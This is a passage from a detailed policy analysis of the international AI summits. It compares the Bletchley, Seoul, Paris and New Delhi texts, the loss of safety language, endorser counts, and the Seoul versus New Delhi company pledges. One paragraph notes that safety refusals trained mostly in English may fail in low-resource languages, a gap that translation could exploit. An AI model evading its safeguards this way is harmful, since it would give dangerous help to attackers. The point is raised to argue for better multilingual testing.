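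"Potential security aspects" is also ambiguous. Security can mean protecting an AI system from hackers, which seems to be the sense a few words later, where governments recognise "the importance of security in AI systems". It can also mean national security, which is closer to how the renamed British and American testing bodies use it. Their work covers the danger that AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so an official in London could fairly read the phrase as including some frontier risks. Officials elsewhere could read it as ordinary IT security. Neither reading clearly covers a model that deceives its own developers.

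In New Delhi, governments also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". At Bletchley Park they had written that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. In Seoul, ministers added that they had a role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models. The New Delhi declaration includes neither a special responsibility for developers nor outside evaluation. Governments keep a role in "appropriate policy frameworks", which should enable innovation and promote the public interest.

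The Bletchley Declaration did not bind companies either, even though the word "voluntary" does not appear in it, so the contrast with New Delhi is easy to overstate. In New Delhi, governments gave up a public expectation that developers would answer to somebody outside the company. This changes little in law, but the earlier declarations offered little beyond public expectations.

The passage ends with the Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note. The Commons is a shared library of testing tools proposed by the summit's safety working group. It is to include "benchmarks and best practices", where benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models. The library is the declaration's most practical safety measure. It helps countries check the AI they use, but nobody has to check a model before its release.

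### What "take note of" means

In the New Delhi declaration, governments "take note of" initiatives or documents from the working groups six times. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"*, adopted in September 2001 as decision 55/488, describes both as "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval".

The AI summits are not UN meetings, so the decision does not formally govern their texts. But many of the same foreign ministries deal with both, and they would have good reason to read the phrase the same way. On that reading, a government that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration has acknowledged that the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI exists, without expressing approval of it or joining it.

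The declaration uses such a neutral phrase because many of its endorsers had not signed the charter, and a stronger verb would have meant approving it. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself, far fewer than endorsed the declaration.

The wording on the Trusted AI Commons is slightly stronger than on most of the other initiatives, because governments "recognize" its development. The wording is strongest on the principles for energy-efficient AI. Governments recognized that these "would guide us", which implies some intention to follow them.

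The Paris summit had already moved some way in this direction. In a Council of the EU draft of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated three days before the summit, participants "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The final text replaced this activity, which someone could have asked about later, with an acknowledgement that participants "take notes of" discussions about governance in other forums.

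### Why a word might go missing

When a word disappears from a declaration, governments may have moved to a different subject, given the same subject a new name, or dropped the word so that more of them could agree. All three explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

There is good evidence that the working group's safety work continued under a different name. The group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". What Singh and colleagues call the group's "AI Safety Commons" appears there as the Trusted AI Commons. The passage already had its final wording in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, so this was not a last-minute change at the summit.

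Renaming explains what happened to the word "safety" much better than what happened to frontier risk. Some of the old content is still there under new names, in the form of shared tools and benchmarks. But there is nothing in the text about weapons, human oversight, risk thresholds or testing before release under any name.

Reaching agreement plausibly requires weaker wording in general. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) considers a small group of the most advanced AI nations, which could make decisions more efficiently and produce more tangible results. By the same logic, a summit that needs almost everyone's support is likely to produce a less substantive text.

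At the 2024 Seoul summit, the more detailed safety language had the wider support. Twenty-seven countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, backed the ministers' statement, which has detailed language on biological weapons and loss of control. A smaller group of leaders issued the vaguer declaration. Those leaders also welcomed a UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which had passed by consensus. At least in 2024, a wide range of countries could accept the word "safe" and, in the ministers' case, much of the substance.

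India also talked about AI safety. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and "human safety", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. In September 2026 India hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. In their declaration, the leaders called for safety as well as access and recognised that AI carries risks, according to Mithun MK's *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026).

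So if the word "safety" was dropped in exchange for something, it was probably the agreement of particular governments more than the number of signatures. The BRICS case suggests that India, China and Russia could accept the word, but it is not conclusive, because seven months had passed and several serious AI incidents had become public in that time. The return of the word also did not restore the agenda from Bletchley Park. MK complained that the BRICS leaders treated safety as one item in a list and offered no restraint on frontier development.

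Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute gave a less charitable explanation, telling Agence France-Presse that such wide support, especially from the United States, showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved". The text certainly suits companies, but wide support is weak evidence of whose interests shaped it. A declaration that requires almost nothing of anyone is easy for every government to sign, including those with no AI industry to please.

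### Did safety survive under another name?

Two think tanks read the declaration differently. Participants from Brookings, under the heading "AI safety abides", cited its sentence on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as evidence that safety still played a part. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's (IAPS) *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* concluded that the declaration omitted "any reference to frontier AI or associated risks", unlike the Bletchley Park and Seoul declarations.

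They are partly talking about different things. Apart from that one sentence, Brookings draws its evidence from outside the declaration: the International AI Safety Report, American guidance on the government's own use of AI, panels at the summit, and the renamed American institute, which still convenes the network of testing bodies. This evidence supports the view that safety work continued, but it cannot show that governments in New Delhi agreed to support that work, and the declaration does not mention any of it.

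IAPS has the better case on the text itself. The phrase "potential security aspects" might include some frontier risks, but it specifies no danger, type of model or task, so a government couldn't hold another to it. The concern that AI should be reliable enough for people to trust and use remains in the text. This is a real part of safety, and it may be the most pressing part for a country that imports its AI.

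IAPS contrasted New Delhi with Bletchley Park and Seoul but skipped Paris, where the word "frontier" had already been dropped. Supporters of the Paris statement still called the first two summits "essential" to international cooperation on AI safety, just as the leaders in Seoul had said they were building on Bletchley Park. Governments in New Delhi did not mention any of the three earlier summits, so a reader could not tell from their declaration alone that the series began with a meeting about catastrophic risk.

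## Speeches, signatures and drafting in Paris and New Delhi

The word "frontier" had disappeared from the summit texts by February 2025, a year before the New Delhi summit. The speeches and announcements in Paris help explain why, as do the different reasons the United States and the United Kingdom had for refusing to sign the Paris statement.

### Investment in Paris

France gave its summit five themes, from AI in the public interest to global governance, and many of the announcements there were about investment. President Emmanuel Macron said that private investors had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France. He expected €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a very large data centre campus, and €20 billion from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, a €200 billion initiative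 that included €20 billion for four "gigafactories" to train very large models.

The public-interest announcements were much smaller. France announced a $400 million endowment for Current AI, a new foundation to support shared resources such as high-quality datasets and open-source tools. France and two UN agencies started a Coalition for Sustainable AI with 11 countries and 37 technology companies. Several companies backed free tools for detecting images of child sexual abuse.

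Macron, who hosted the Paris summit, called for lighter regulation, as Washington did. He complained that Europe was "too slow" for investors and wanted the EU to simplify its rules. Modi spoke of the need to "democratise technology", above all for the Global South, and this became the theme of his own summit a year later. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" on risk. Some policymakers in New Delhi told Fortune's reporter that the shift from governance to commerce had started in Paris, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

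### Two refusals in Paris

The US vice president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Brookings recalled that he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". He also told other leaders not to cooperate on AI with "authoritarian regimes", which many listeners took to mean China, one of the countries that endorsed the statement. Singh and colleagues base their explanation of why the US refused to endorse the statement on this speech, so their explanation is partly an inference.

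The British government said in a brief statement that the Paris text was not clear enough about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The United States had the opposite concern, that there would be too much governance.

Both governments probably had time to study the text. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), EU member states had unanimously approved it by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit. Participants made at least one change after that.

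Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris statement looks weaker after New Delhi. The United Kingdom endorsed the 2026 declaration, even though it has less on global governance than the Paris statement and its few words on security are vague. British officials may have liked the new emphasis on security, since they had renamed their testing body the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. Or they may have preferred to side with the United States at both summits. The second explanation is simpler, but it is a guess about motives.

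### The American message in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he brought an under secretary of state, an under secretary of commerce and the ambassador to India. Kratsios announced new financing for countries that buy American AI, a scheme to bring foreign companies into American export packages, and a technical branch of the Peace Corps, the US volunteer service.

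"We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios said on 20 February, according to the White House's transcript, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He also argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

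The second argument resembles the Indian worry that safety rules could become a pretext for withholding technology. But Kratsios gave no example of a safety policy that had been used this way. His closest example was the previous US administration's export framework, which he said had put India in a second tier, but that was an American restriction unrelated to the summits. It is also odd for a government that wants to sell the largest AI companies' products to criticize policies that protect those companies.

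Kratsios welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" in the summits' names, but doubted that the changes were "much more than cosmetic". He complained that many international forums, including the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, still had an "atmosphere of fear".

India and the United States signed a joint statement on AI the same day. According to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*, S. Krishnan of India's IT ministry signed for India, and Ambassador Sergio Gor and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg signed for the United States. The statement is an addendum to the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains that India had just joined. IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reported that the two governments rejected the "paralysis of fear" in the statement. They also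 promised an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report.

Two governments wrote this text for themselves, so it shows what they had in common better than a declaration that dozens of others had to accept. It is a less reliable guide to what India thinks about risk, because Indian officials seem to have adjusted their language to suit their partners. Seven months later, India and the other BRICS countries called for AI safety in their own declaration.

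### China and France

China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to Paris, where a new Chinese AI safety association also had a prominent launch. Its delegation in New Delhi was smaller, made fewer announcements and was led by a lower-ranking official, Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology. IAPS reports that Chen repeated China's support for closer cooperation on global AI governance, which Kratsios rejected. China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

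Observers explained China's low profile differently. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's summary, took it as a sign of growing geopolitical competition. IAPS pointed out that the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday. Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026), a report for TIME, described China as "all but absent" and mentioned both the holiday and China's rivalry with India. The holiday could explain a small delegation without any political motive. If China had wanted to snub India, it could have declined to sign the declaration, as the United States had done in Paris.

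In his New Delhi speech, Macron praised India for its "deliberate sovereign choice" to develop small language models that run on smartphones, and said that Europe and India had both been right to choose independence. For France, AI sovereignty meant not depending on a few powerful foreign companies, while India wanted to build its own capability from the ground up. Kratsios thought complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology available, by which he meant American technology.

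The declaration promises to respect "national sovereignty" without defining it, so all three governments could endorse the phrase. Their differences over its meaning mattered more than usual in early 2026 because President Trump had recently threatened to take Greenland by force. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Nolan that American officials did not understand how much this had changed European attitudes. India also had difficulties with sovereignty that week, when the organisers removed a university from the exhibition for presenting a Chinese robot dog as its own work.

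### Calls for a global body

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made one of the most ambitious proposals on frontier risk. He suggested a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. OpenAI had first suggested this in 2023. Altman argued that it would help countries respond quickly as risks changed, and he thought early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

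IAPS found it unclear how an IAEA for AI would work. Inspectors at a nuclear site can measure uranium, but there is no agreed way to measure a model's dangerous capabilities. The proposal also needed the support of the United States, whose delegation had come to New Delhi to argue against global governance. OpenAI took little risk in proposing an agency that its own government was unlikely to accept, so the speech is weak evidence that the company wanted inspections soon.

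António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke on the same day as Kratsios and warned that a few countries or private interests should not decide the future of AI. He promoted "science-led governance", starting with a new UN scientific panel of 40 experts. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made a similar argument, according to NDTV's *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored*.

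People in New Delhi discussed severe risks on stage and off. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that participants had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever". He regretted that none of this reached the official outcome.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that a broad summit could do much about frontier AI. He told Perrigo that companies build the most advanced systems almost entirely in the United States, with a few in China, so other governments have little leverage. If he is right, stronger wording from 90 countries would have changed little without serious support from the United States and China. That is a reason to expect little from a large summit, but a weaker reason to avoid raising the subject at one, because countries without frontier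 developers would still suffer the effects of an accident.

### A text that was ready early

EU documents record part of the drafting. In mid-January 2026, the European Commission told member states that it meant to join discussions on a summit text (Council of the European Union, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions*, 2026). On 10 February, nine days before the leaders met, the Council circulated a "revised" draft.

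That draft differs from the declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs later published only in a few spelling and grammar corrections and one added comma. A second copy, which the Council of the EU sent out on 13 February, has the same wording as the first. Governments must have finished any bargaining over the substance before 10 February, so the speeches in New Delhi had no effect on it. The word "revised" means that at least one earlier version existed, and that version would be the best evidence of what governments took out.

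The declaration was due on Friday 20 February, but India held it until Saturday. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told reporters on Friday that there was already "huge consensus" and "we are just trying to maximize the number", according to Common Dreams. He expected at least 70 endorsements and hoped for more than 80. The wording did not change in that time, which supports his account that officials were using the delay to collect more endorsements.

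### Who asked for the changes?

DGA Group wrote that parts of the declaration "appear to have been softened under external pressure", citing the renaming of the AI Safety Commons and the absence of the word "inclusivity". It did not say who applied the pressure.

The change from "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons" is well documented, and DGA Group says it happened during the negotiations. But neither DGA Group nor Singh and colleagues identify who asked for it.

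US influence is the most obvious explanation for the declaration's shift away from safety. The United States had removed "safety" from the name of its testing institute in 2025, and at the New Delhi summit, Kratsios attacked the focus on safety. He also described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", and neither word appears in the declaration, even though one of India's three themes was the planet. MeriTalk, a US government technology news site, noted that the declaration's passage on voluntary, industry-led measures matched the Trump administration's positions.

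But India may have preferred the new name for its own reasons. In the interview by Singh and Ravindran, the chair of the working group argued that trust is broader than safety, because people also have to see that AI is safe. He remembered discussions about wording but no disagreement about the substance of the group's work. He was defending the summit's approach in general, though, and did not explain the name change. His group also kept "Safe and Trusted" in its own name, so preferring "trusted" did not require dropping "safe". Outside pressure, most likely American, seems the better explanation, but the evidence for it comes from what Washington said and did elsewhere.

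The evidence about "inclusivity" is weaker. DGA Group observed that inclusivity was central to Modi's address and missing from the final text. But Modi spoke on 19 February, and the word was already missing from the 10 February draft. Comparing the speech with the final text therefore doesn't show whether a government had the word removed or the drafters never used it.

DGA Group also reported that the EU endorsed the declaration while "reportedly withholding support" for certain deliverables that it thought duplicated UN work. The public record shows only the endorsement. According to the Austrian Parliament, the EU ambassadors' agenda for 18 February included a decision to approve the text by written procedure. Two days later, the European Commission announced its support without any reservation in *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026).

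The two accounts are compatible, because endorsing the declaration did not mean joining the working groups' initiatives. The declaration also describes the summit's work as complementary to "existing international and other initiatives", which would have helped answer a complaint about duplication. It is unknown whether the EU asked for those words.

The Commission presented its endorsement as part of "strengthening global AI governance". Kratsios rejected global AI governance on the same day, and the United States then endorsed the same text. The Commission and the United States are very unlikely to have agreed on what they were supporting.

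### The Trusted AI Commons

According to *India AI Summit*, an analysis by the Indian think tank CPPR, the Commons is to be an open, federated repository, so resources can stay with the organisations that made them. It is to include benchmarks, auditing instruments and methods for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Ravindran said that developing countries lack a clear idea of what safety means in their conditions and the tools to test for it. A hospital that works in a language with little training data, for instance, cannot rely on a benchmark written in English. The Commons would bring together scattered work on such problems and show researchers where the gaps are. He said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea, and that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had agreed to publicise the resources in its repositories.

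Ravindran acknowledged that governments had not committed enough money for the Commons to develop anything itself, so at first it would only collect and promote other people's work. He expected India to host it. In June 2026, four months after the summit, his team had started to gather material but had not yet announced the repository. The lack of money probably limits the Commons more than the loss of the word "safety" does.

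### Counting the endorsers

Published counts of endorsers range from 86 to 92. Most of the variation comes from late additions, and the rest from confusion between countries and organisations. The two organisations that endorsed the declaration are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor rural areas.

| Stage | Countries | Organisations | Total | Countries added |
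|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement on 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 | |
| List from the embassy in Belgrade | 87 | 2 | 89 | Bangladesh |
| Later update from the IT ministry | 89 | 2 | 91 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| Foreign ministry's list | 90 | 2 | 92 | Colombia |

The final count of signatories was 90 countries and two organisations. The National (2026) correctly gave the first breakdown as 86 countries and two international organisations. Global Government Forum then reported 89 countries and the EU, but the list from the Embassy of India in Belgrade shows that 89 was the total at that stage. Singh and colleagues made a similar mistake with the final figure, reporting 92 countries, the EU and IFAD, which would total 94.

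Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi text, compared with 58 for the Paris statement. Fifty-one endorsed both, and 39 endorsed only the New Delhi text, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Seven countries that endorsed the Paris statement are not on India's list: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican.

Nigeria's absence is surprising because the country co-chaired one of the summit's working groups. The absence may not be political, since several countries were slow to register their support. Still, the summit was meant to represent the Global South, and it ended without the endorsement of Nigeria or South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies.

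### Why Washington signed

The American endorsement surprised some people. On the Friday, Common Dreams had reported that the United States would apparently not sign, though it seems to have based this on Kratsios's speech. Kratsios did not mention the declaration in that speech or in an interview with Ratna for Fox News about his strategy, so any explanation of why the United States endorsed it is an inference.

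Singh and colleagues credit Indian diplomacy, and see the American and British signatures as a sign that India succeeded in balancing different approaches to AI. The timing gives this some support. India joined Pax Silica and signed the joint statement on the Friday, and the United States was listed on the declaration by Saturday night. Relations had been poor because of India's purchases of Russian oil, so Washington had a reason to avoid embarrassing its host just as relations were improving. But good relations cannot be the whole explanation. Kratsios was willing to criticise the UN and mock the summits' new names at India's own summit, and he would probably have been just as willing to leave a text he disliked unsigned.

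The New Delhi declaration was non-binding, but so was the Paris statement, which the United States had refused to sign. The content of the two texts better explains why it signed only the second. The Paris statement had "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title and covered subjects such as market concentration. The New Delhi declaration left these out and added industry-led measures and respect for national sovereignty. An American official could sign it without appearing to accept anything that Vance or Kratsios had attacked.

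Brookings suggested that the signature might show "some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation". It said Kratsios had called regulatory frameworks a "necessity", but in the transcript he used that word about countries' strategic autonomy. He did say that policy frameworks were "necessary" to earn public trust, but he was talking about laws inside the United States. He also advised other countries against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, a description that fits much of the declaration.

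Washington clearly wanted some voluntary cooperation, such as common technical standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. But it was not open to cooperation on frontier risk. Shortly before the summit, it had declined to back the International AI Safety Report, which commits governments to nothing.

The inoffensive text is therefore the best-supported explanation, though Indian diplomacy probably helped. The two are hard to separate, because it took diplomacy to produce a declaration that Washington could accept, and India may have made concessions on the wording before 10 February to achieve this. American officials took much the same position in New Delhi as in Paris, but the New Delhi text was acceptable to them.

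## Company pledges in Seoul and New Delhi

The company commitments from Seoul and New Delhi both have "Frontier AI" in the title. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to control severe risks, while the 13 that signed in New Delhi promised to share data on how people use AI and to test it in more languages.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In Seoul, each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's written policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous and what to do then. The promise appears before the numbered clauses in the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

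Eight clauses follow, and the first four cover the substance:

- **Clause I.** Companies will assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider how well their safeguards work as well as what the model can do.
- **Clause II.** They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they reduced it, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples.
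- **Clause III.** They will describe the safeguards that keep risks below those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.
- **Clause IV.** They will say in advance what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk down.

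The remaining clauses cover how companies will carry this out. They will keep improving their methods (V), assign staff and resources (VI), be open about their progress (VII), and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking them (VIII). Companies may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, or would harm their commercial interests more than it would benefit society. They should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

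The promise in clause IV goes further than anything governments wrote in the summit declarations. It is also easy to comply with formally, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. Governments contribute only "as appropriate". A company could comply with every clause by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it, although outsiders could then read the threshold and object.

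Companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as hiring people to attack their models and labelling AI-generated video. The last item was to build frontier models that help with "the world's greatest challenges", so the Seoul pledges already included one line about spreading AI's benefits.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi commitments on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduced "two significant commitments" and then listed four. The last three were versions of the same commitment, so the total was two.

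Under the first, companies will publish usage statistics based on anonymised and aggregated data, either directly or through international collaborations, according to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* Aggregated data can show what share of requests involve programming, for example, but not individual conversations. India's IT ministry wanted the figures as evidence for policy on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", Global Government Forum reported. Companies are to publish them by the next summit, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group. That gives them until June 2027.

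Under the second commitment, companies will work together on tools and benchmarks that measure how well AI performs in under-represented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. They remain free to choose the tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Each company can therefore decide which languages to test and what counts as a good result.

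| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Use of AI, and its quality across languages and cultures |
| What companies will publish | A safety framework with risk thresholds | Anonymised statistics on usage |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | Geneva summit, June 2027 |
| What they will test | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Performance in under-represented languages and settings |
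| Role of outsiders | Companies must explain it, if there is one | Not specified in published summaries |
| If a model does badly | Reduce the risk or, in the extreme, do not build or release it | Not specified in published summaries |

The usage data could still be valuable. Governments are planning retraining schemes with little idea of which tasks people already hand to AI, and only the companies can see this directly. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that brings together companies and civil society, argued after the summit for "real-time standardized monitoring" of AI's effects. The New Delhi pledge falls short of that because each company selects and defines its own figures, which will make them hard to compare. Data collected to study jobs is also unlikely to reveal much about rare attempts to misuse a model.

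### Who signed

Seven companies signed both sets, including most of the best-known American developers.

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Seoul at launch, not named for New Delhi | G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
| New Delhi only | BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI, Soket |

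The New Delhi list is incomplete. The Asia Group named 11 companies. Singh and colleagues counted 13 but named only five, all of which are among the Asia Group's 11. The two unnamed companies may also have signed in Seoul, so seven is the minimum number that signed in both cities. The transcript of the announcement does not identify them, since Vaishnaw called 12 people to the stage by first name only. The transcript also records BharatGen as "Bharat Jain", whom Digital Watch then described as an individual innovator.

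The Seoul list has grown since its launch. Nvidia, which mainly designs chips, joined in February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported this on the Friday before the Paris summit, and the UK government updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page the same day to add further organisations.

The four Indian companies did not sign the Seoul pledges at launch, and they made no promise on severe risk in New Delhi. This matters less than it might seem because the Seoul pledges apply only to frontier models, and the larger of the two models Sarvam launched at the summit, with 105 billion parameters, is probably well short of the frontier. The New Delhi commitments also have "frontier" in their title, although the term fits some signatories better than others.

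### What testing in more languages adds to safety

AI models do not work equally well in the world's 7,000 or so languages, and the tests used to evaluate them also cover those languages unevenly. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Research survey of existing tests, which found that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. The paper calls the New Delhi pledge "a massive step forward" and the result of years of work by language researchers and campaigners.

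Translating an English test is not enough. A health test written for American users may leave out questions that Indian patients ask about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries. For a chatbot that gives reproductive health advice in the Philippines, Bhatia and colleagues would use test questions on that subject, written in Tagalog, that reflect local stigma and barriers to care. A general test of the model's Tagalog would miss most of this. They pointed to Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with Indian community health workers, who knew which terms patients use and how long patients want answers to be.

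This is safety in the ordinary sense, since a wrong answer about symptoms can hurt someone. Multilingual testing can also matter for frontier risk. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but if most of the training examples are in English, the models may refuse less reliably in a language with little data. Anyone with translation software could exploit such a gap, so testing safeguards in Zulu or Assamese would also protect people who speak neither language.

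Whether the New Delhi pledge has this effect depends on what companies choose to test. A benchmark of accuracy in Assamese can measure whether a model gives farmers good advice, but not whether it refuses to help with a weapon. Improving a model's Hindi also does not remove the dangers it poses in English. Even a thorough multilingual test would leave out much of what the Seoul pledges cover, including the theft of model weights and models that evade human control.

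Bhatia and colleagues also worried about who does the testing, because some companies that give outside researchers access to their models choose the researchers themselves. They wanted evaluators who are independent of the companies, legal protection for good-faith research, and regular publication of detailed results. The same measures would improve the Seoul pledges, under which companies need only explain what role outsiders have.

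### How far companies kept the Seoul pledges

The promise to publish a safety policy by the Paris summit is the easiest to check because it had a deadline. METR (2025), a US research group that evaluates AI models, found 12 published policies in March 2025, a month after the summit. One was from Nvidia, which was not among the 16 original signatories, so at most 11 of those companies had published a policy that METR counted, and at least five had not. xAI's policy was still a draft.

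The summit deadline probably still had some effect, since it gave companies a reason to finish policies that some might have written anyway. METR's March 2025 analysis covered nine more policies than its comparison seven months earlier, which included only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The additions included the policies of Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and G42.

Progress then slowed. IAPS reported after the New Delhi summit that several signatories had still not published a framework, a year past the deadline. It also found that companies' openness and use of outside evaluators had been uneven.

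According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the published policies have much in common. Developers commit to testing whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability, protecting the weights of more dangerous models more strongly, and safeguarding against misuse once a model is in use. They also set conditions for halting development or deployment if the safeguards are inadequate. As written, these commitments cover the central promises of clauses I to IV.

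The thresholds are harder to judge, because each company defines them differently:

- OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at the first makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the second opens up new ones.
- Anthropic has separate thresholds for weapons, for AI that does AI research, and for autonomy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of company policies, noted that Anthropic had not explained how it defined them. The company admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".
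- Meta starts from scenarios that could end in catastrophe and asks how much a model would contribute to carrying them out. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the scenarios distinguish between attackers with high and low skill, and between governments and other groups.

Anthropic's case shows how difficult it is to say whether a company has complied. In clause II, companies promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, and the institute's criticism on that point is fair. But Anthropic keeps a more detailed list of worrying weapons capabilities, which it shares only with selected bodies, such as the government's AI safety institute and an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Clause VII allows this, since a public list of the most important capabilities could help an attacker. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has withheld an explanation for good reason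 or doesn't have one.

Counting policies is a reasonable way to check whether companies kept their promise to publish one, but none of this evidence shows whether they would keep their promise to stop when a threshold would block a release.

Companies also faced overlapping requests for information. MLex (2025) reported from the Paris summit that responses to earlier pledges, including those from Seoul, were "proving patchy". Speakers there, including one from Cohere, complained that the voluntary schemes were making things more complex for developers. Some experts thought legislation might be needed to understand the risks clearly and simplify reporting.

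### What has come of the New Delhi pledges

As of early December 2026, no company seems to have published usage statistics expressly under the New Delhi commitments, but the deadline is still six months away. In April, NeGD (2026), a digital governance body within the Indian government, presented the commitments as an achievement of the summit but reported no results.

It will also be hard to tell what the usage pledge changes. Anthropic had been publishing reports on how people use its Claude models since early 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. These two companies may need to do little more than continue publishing to keep the pledge, though companies that have published less will have to do more.

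Three companies announced work on languages at the summit. The Asia Group reported that Anthropic would develop locally relevant tests with three Indian organisations: Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, whose software is used in courtrooms. Cohere's research arm launched models that cover more than 70 languages, and Sarvam launched models for 22 Indian languages. The new models are useful to people who speak those languages, but releasing them does not fulfil the companies' promise of better tests.

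The Asia Group expected companies to report their progress through an existing channel, such as the Hiroshima reporting framework. The G7, a group of rich democracies, began the Hiroshima process in 2023, and the OECD runs the reporting. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Brookings thought the framework would have more effect if more people knew about it, companies were clearer about who would read their reports, and someone did more to verify them. Reports on the New Delhi pledges would have the same weaknesses if companies filed them there.

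The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes a question on how a company defines thresholds for severe risk, with a footnote that refers to the Seoul commitments. Companies that use the framework to report on languages and jobs will therefore also face a question about the Seoul promises, which the New Delhi commitments leave out.

### Parts of the Seoul pledges in law

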